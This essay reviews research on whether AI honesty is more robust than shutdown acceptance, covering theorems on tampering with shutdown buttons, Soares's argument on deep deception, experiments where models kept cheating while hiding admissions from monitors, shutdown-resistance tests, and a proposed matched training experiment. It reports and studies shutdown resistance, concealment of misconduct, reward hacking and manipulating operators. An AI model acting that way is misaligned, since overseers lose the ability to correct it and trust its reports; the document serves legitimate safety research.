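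Thorstad describes simple agents of this kind trained by Carissa Cullen and colleagues. The agents collect coins on a small grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. The training aims to make them choose each available run length equally often. On the researchers' measure, an even split between two lengths scores 1, while a 90:10 split scores about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent still chooses the short run half the time when a longer run would let it do far more good. An honest report written after the work is done doesn't reduce performance in this way, so developers have less reason to give up honest reporting.

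### Thorstad's answer from conditional preferences

Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he argues that it does not describe an agent that someone has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat, but its preference given the order is to let go, and Thorstad reads the theorem as covering only unconditional preferences.

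A request to shut down can change an agent's choice in two ways. It can change what the agent believes, because an urgent order is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous. If the order lowers the value of staying on from 10 to 2 in the example above, then by the theorem the agent will help bring about its own shutdown. The request can also make the agent care about tampering. An agent that respects people's wishes may not care about blocking a button that nobody has mentioned, but may object to blocking it after an order to stop. The theorem then no longer applies, because the agent is no longer indifferent to tampering.

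An agent that defers because of what it believes will do so only while it thinks that people are more likely to be right than it would be after considering all the available evidence. A commenter on the forum post *Simplifying Corrigibility* raises this objection to a similar proposal. Respect for the request itself doesn't have this weakness, but someone then has to show that training can instil enough of it. Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies instead with those who expect agents to lack this respect. In his view, an agent would have to be almost unconcerned with human wishes to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and he sees no argument that future agents will be like that.

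The shutdown experiments support a modest version of his view, since most of the resistance disappeared when the prompt clearly told models to allow shutdown. But a model that prefers to stop only if ordered to may still try to avoid the order, just as a dog that would rather not be told to stop has a reason to eat where nobody is looking. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would count an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. Reliable shutdown therefore also requires some honesty, at least about anything that would make an overseer want to shut the model down.

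### Whether honesty escapes the problem

*Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that much of what people want from a corrigible system, including that it not manipulate them, is not "anti-natural", a term it uses narrowly for properties that can't be expressed as a ranking of end states. Designers can write a goal that includes nobody having been misled, and the agent then has a reason to keep that part of the goal. They can't do the same with a willingness to let people replace the goal, because the agent judges the replacement by the goal it already has.

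A commenter asked how anyone could tell, from the physical state of the universe in 100 years, whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. The post's author conceded that the tools to make an AI prefer low-impact, reversible actions don't exist yet, and hoped that such actions would prevent manipulation in the short term. The objection is a good one, because a lie is an action and may leave no mark on the final outcome. The post's claim also covers only an AI that already doesn't mind having its goals changed, so even on this view honesty becomes easy only after someone has solved the harder problem of building such an AI.

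Thornley's theorem also applies to honesty if the overseer's discovery of some misconduct takes the place of the button press, although Thornley does not make this argument himself. The same reasoning then implies that an agent will conceal the misconduct if it prefers that the overseer not find out, can make discovery less likely without giving up anything it values, and does not care about lying as such. Honesty is easier to instil than shutdown acceptance only if training can produce a dislike of lying more reliably than a dislike of tampering.

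Soares doubts that training can reliably produce disclosure. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), he argues that deception is not a simple property of thoughts that a developer can find and remove. Training may teach a system to avoid thoughts that look deceptive, but a capable system constantly combines general methods of reasoning that are each useful and innocent. Some combinations will give it the benefits of deceiving its overseers without any thought it was trained to avoid. Developers can't train it to stop combining methods, because that ability is much of what makes it intelligent. Training away the visible signs of deception also doesn't change whether deception would advance the system's goals.

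Soares sees two ways to address deception. Developers could build a system whose goals deception would never serve, or they could understand its thinking well enough to know that it will never arrive at deception. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, told him that most people had in mind something closer to training an AI to report its own reasoning faithfully. Soares has the same worry about this approach. He replied that the difficulty is the AI's indifference to reporting what it knows, rather than a failure to understand itself. He also gives little weight to honesty in weaker systems, because a trained reluctance may not carry over to more abstract plans. People who would never stab a hundred civilians, for example, may still be willing to drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands.

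### How far the 2025 finding supports Soares

The 2025 OpenAI finding fits what Soares says about incentives. Training penalized admissions, but cheating still earned a reward, so the model kept cheating. However, Soares lists this kind of failure, in which training against deceptive thoughts only makes them unreadable, among the obstacles people already knew about. His essay is about a deeper problem, which he thinks would remain even if developers could read every thought.

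The finding also requires much less of the model than Soares's argument does. As the example of 16 attempts showed, training can produce silence in a model that has no aim of deceiving anyone. The training procedure does the searching that Soares expects the model to do, so the finding is not evidence that models notice the advantages of deception and reason their way towards it.

If training rewards alone explain the silence, it should spread gradually, mainly on tasks like those where admissions lost reward. Soares's argument predicts deception even where training never penalized honesty, perhaps suddenly, once a model is capable enough to recognize the benefit. The closest evidence for this is the experiment in which invented documents about a monitor made a model's reasoning less explicit without any reward or penalty. But the researchers had already taught the model to conceal defects,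 so the aim of concealment came from them.

Confession training is a small-scale attempt at Soares's first way out, because it changes which report earns more reward instead of punishing thoughts that look dishonest. Its success suggests that the approach works where a judge can check the confession. Confession training does not remove other incentives a model might have to deceive people.

### Human concepts and a stable region of corrigibility

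Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more hopeful. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of human writing, so it has to learn what honesty means very early. He thinks this makes such concepts more likely to structure what the model wants. By contrast, evolution could not direct people's desires at reproductive success itself, because for most of their history they had no concept of it. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, and that models may have quite alien motives.

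Carlsmith also argues that motives can be imperfect and still safe. An AI that reshaped the distant future according to slightly wrong values might destroy nearly everything people care about. An AI that follows instructions and refuses certain kinds of action only needs to refuse them in the dangerous situations it meets. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would, yet they can be reliable enough to use. A refusal to lie is a motive of this sort because it concerns actions rather than long-term outcomes. Carlsmith concedes that an AI with some long-term aims might look for the nearest harmful plan that its principles allow. He would also consider it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in a system smarter than people.

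Carlsmith's argument seems to imply that honesty is more stable than shutdown acceptance, though he does not compare the two. Human writing is full of people who praise honesty and sometimes suffer for it, but has far fewer who calmly let others end their lives. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist both death and brainwashing. Honesty's advantage may be modest, however, because human writing is also full of excuses and cover-ups.

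Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that would undermine this kind of optimism. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have led it to perform perfectly in training. In some unfamiliar situations, nearly all of those goals are better served by staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption because models do apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. If the assumption were true, it would undermine honesty just as much, since training would place no limits on what a model reported in unfamiliar situations. But in one experiment, training models to admit factual errors also made them confess hidden objectives, which is evidence against the assumption.

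Defenders of corrigibility sometimes argue that it has a stable region, in which a nearly corrigible system becomes more so. As *Simplifying Corrigibility* summarizes the idea, an AI that wants roughly what people want will want to be correctable, because people want that, and will help remove its own remaining faults. Critics reply that such an AI could give up being correctable in the short term to get more of what it values in the long term. Yudkowsky and Soares add that training for corrigibility is likely to produce behaviour that looks right in training but diverges from real corrigibility as the system becomes more capable. The dispute is partly about whether a nearly corrigible system becomes more or less corrigible, and researchers could look for either change in current models.

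### What the experiments varied

The table compares the main experiments on disclosure and shutdown acceptance. Some changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while others changed only the prompt.

| Behaviour | Work | What changed | What training discouraged | What restored or increased the behaviour | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | OpenAI's 2025 finding | Weights | Admissions in the chain of thought | None reported | What a monitor could detect |
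| Disclosure | Anwar and colleagues, coding | Weights | Cheating that a monitor detected | Reward for informative reasoning | Share of hacks a monitor detected |
| Disclosure | Barak and colleagues | Weights | Inaccurate or incomplete confessions | Separate reward for honesty | Misconduct admitted in a report |
| Disclosure | Sheshadri and colleagues | Weights | Admissions under questioning | None reported | Confessions to implanted behaviours |
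| Disclosure | Yong and colleagues | Weights, then prompts | Nothing directly | Instruction to disclose | Monitorability score |
| Shutdown acceptance | Schlatter and colleagues | Prompts | Nothing | Instruction that put shutdown first | Whether the model answered later problems |
| Shutdown acceptance | Google DeepMind | Prompts | Nothing | Clearer instructions | The model's next action |
| Shutdown acceptance | Biyani and colleagues | Prompts and signature check | Nothing | A way to verify the request | Response to a single request |
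| Shutdown acceptance | de la Fuente and Conmy | Weights | Nothing directly | None reported | A judge's rating of self-preservation |
| Shutdown acceptance | Cullen and colleagues | Weights | Favouring one length of run | Reward for varied lengths | Evenness of choices on a grid |

These results can't be ranked directly, mainly because they measure different things. Changing the prompt tests when a finished model accepts shutdown, but not how much training would remove that acceptance. A model that accepts shutdown in 98% of runs after one sentence is added to the prompt might stop accepting it after a hundred penalized attempts, or only after a million.

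Neither of the experiments that trained models on shutdown penalized a language model for accepting it. De la Fuente and Conmy used imitation, and Cullen and colleagues used toy agents. Disclosure has often failed when training penalized it, but shutdown acceptance has apparently never been tested this way, so disclosure looks more fragile than the evidence warrants.

Comparing the effects of prompts is slightly fairer, because researchers have tested prompts on both behaviours. Instructions sometimes restored disclosure and usually reduced resistance to shutdown, so both behaviours seem to depend a good deal on instructions. But the sizes of these effects can't be compared directly, because disclosure was measured with a monitorability score and shutdown acceptance with a rate of compliance.

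Equal penalties might not even put equal pressure on the two behaviours. A model loses no reward by leaving an unnecessary admission out of its reasoning, but it usually loses the reward for the rest of the task if it stops early. Biyani and colleagues also point out that they tested only goals that the task gave the model. The arguments about anti-naturalness are more worrying for goals that a model acquires in training, and a prompt may not override those goals.

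### A matched test

A fair comparison would penalize both disclosure and shutdown acceptance in the same model. No published study seems to have done this, so the design that follows is a proposal.

Researchers would start with one model and a set of long coding tasks on which it sometimes cheats. They would train it until it admitted cheating in a report, and stopped when an authorized person told it to, at about the same rate, say 90%. They would then continue training three copies on the same tasks, with the same requests for reports and the same orders to stop:

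- **Disclosure copy:** it loses 0.3 of reward each time it truthfully admits to cheating.
- **Shutdown copy:** it loses 0.3 of reward each time it stops when told to.
- **Control copy:** it receives no penalty for either, which shows how much ordinary training changes both behaviours.

Several precautions would keep the pressure equal. A stopped attempt would receive the average reward for finished attempts at the same task, so that the penalty was the only disadvantage of stopping. Orders to stop would be clearly worded and carry a signature the model could check, so that confusion or suspicion was not mistaken for resistance. The grader would judge cheating from the code and stopping from the record of actions, and would never score the chain of thought. Researchers would also count penalized attempts instead of training steps, because a behaviour receives fewer penalties per step as it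 becomes rarer.

The researchers would mainly measure how many penalties it takes to halve each behaviour on tasks the model had not trained on. For example, if disclosure fell from 90% to 45% after 2,000 penalties and shutdown acceptance halved only after 8,000, disclosure would be easier to remove from that model. With 400 test attempts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Separate training runs could differ by more than that, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment several times and try other penalties.

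The held-out tests should include new wording, tasks other than coding, and situations in which the model could discourage an operator from ordering it to stop. Researchers should test every copy on both behaviours. They would then retrain each of the two penalized copies on the behaviour it lost, using the same reward and number of attempts for each, and measure how much of the behaviour returned. Finally, they would reinstate the penalty. If the behaviour disappeared as quickly as before, the retraining would not have made it more stable.

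| Result | View it would favor |
|---|---|
| Shutdown acceptance disappears sooner and recovers less, and the gap widens in more capable models | Shutdown acceptance is anti-natural in a way that honesty is not |
| Disclosure recovers on the training tasks but not on new ones, especially in more capable models | Training on visible signs of honesty leaves deception useful |
| Disclosure survives on new tasks where shutdown acceptance does not | Human concepts make honesty more stable |
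| Shutdown acceptance partly returns during unrelated training that does not reward it | Corrigibility has a stable region |
| Each penalty weakens both behaviours | The two failures have a common cause |
| Both behaviours fall and recover at about the same rate, and only where the reward changes | Neither is a stable disposition in that model |

If penalizing a model's admissions also made it less willing to accept shutdown, the model might have learned to protect its goals, or it might only have learned to ignore requests in general. Testing the model with a harmless request, such as one to save its files, would help distinguish these explanations. If it ignored that request too, the common cause would probably be general disobedience rather than self-protection.

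Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept a good result from current models as proof of safety, because they worry about systems that could seriously resist correction, and nobody can safely test those. But their argument implies that shutdown acceptance should become harder to preserve as models become more capable. Repeating the experiment on increasingly capable models would test that prediction, provided its supporters agreed beforehand on what size of change would count against it.
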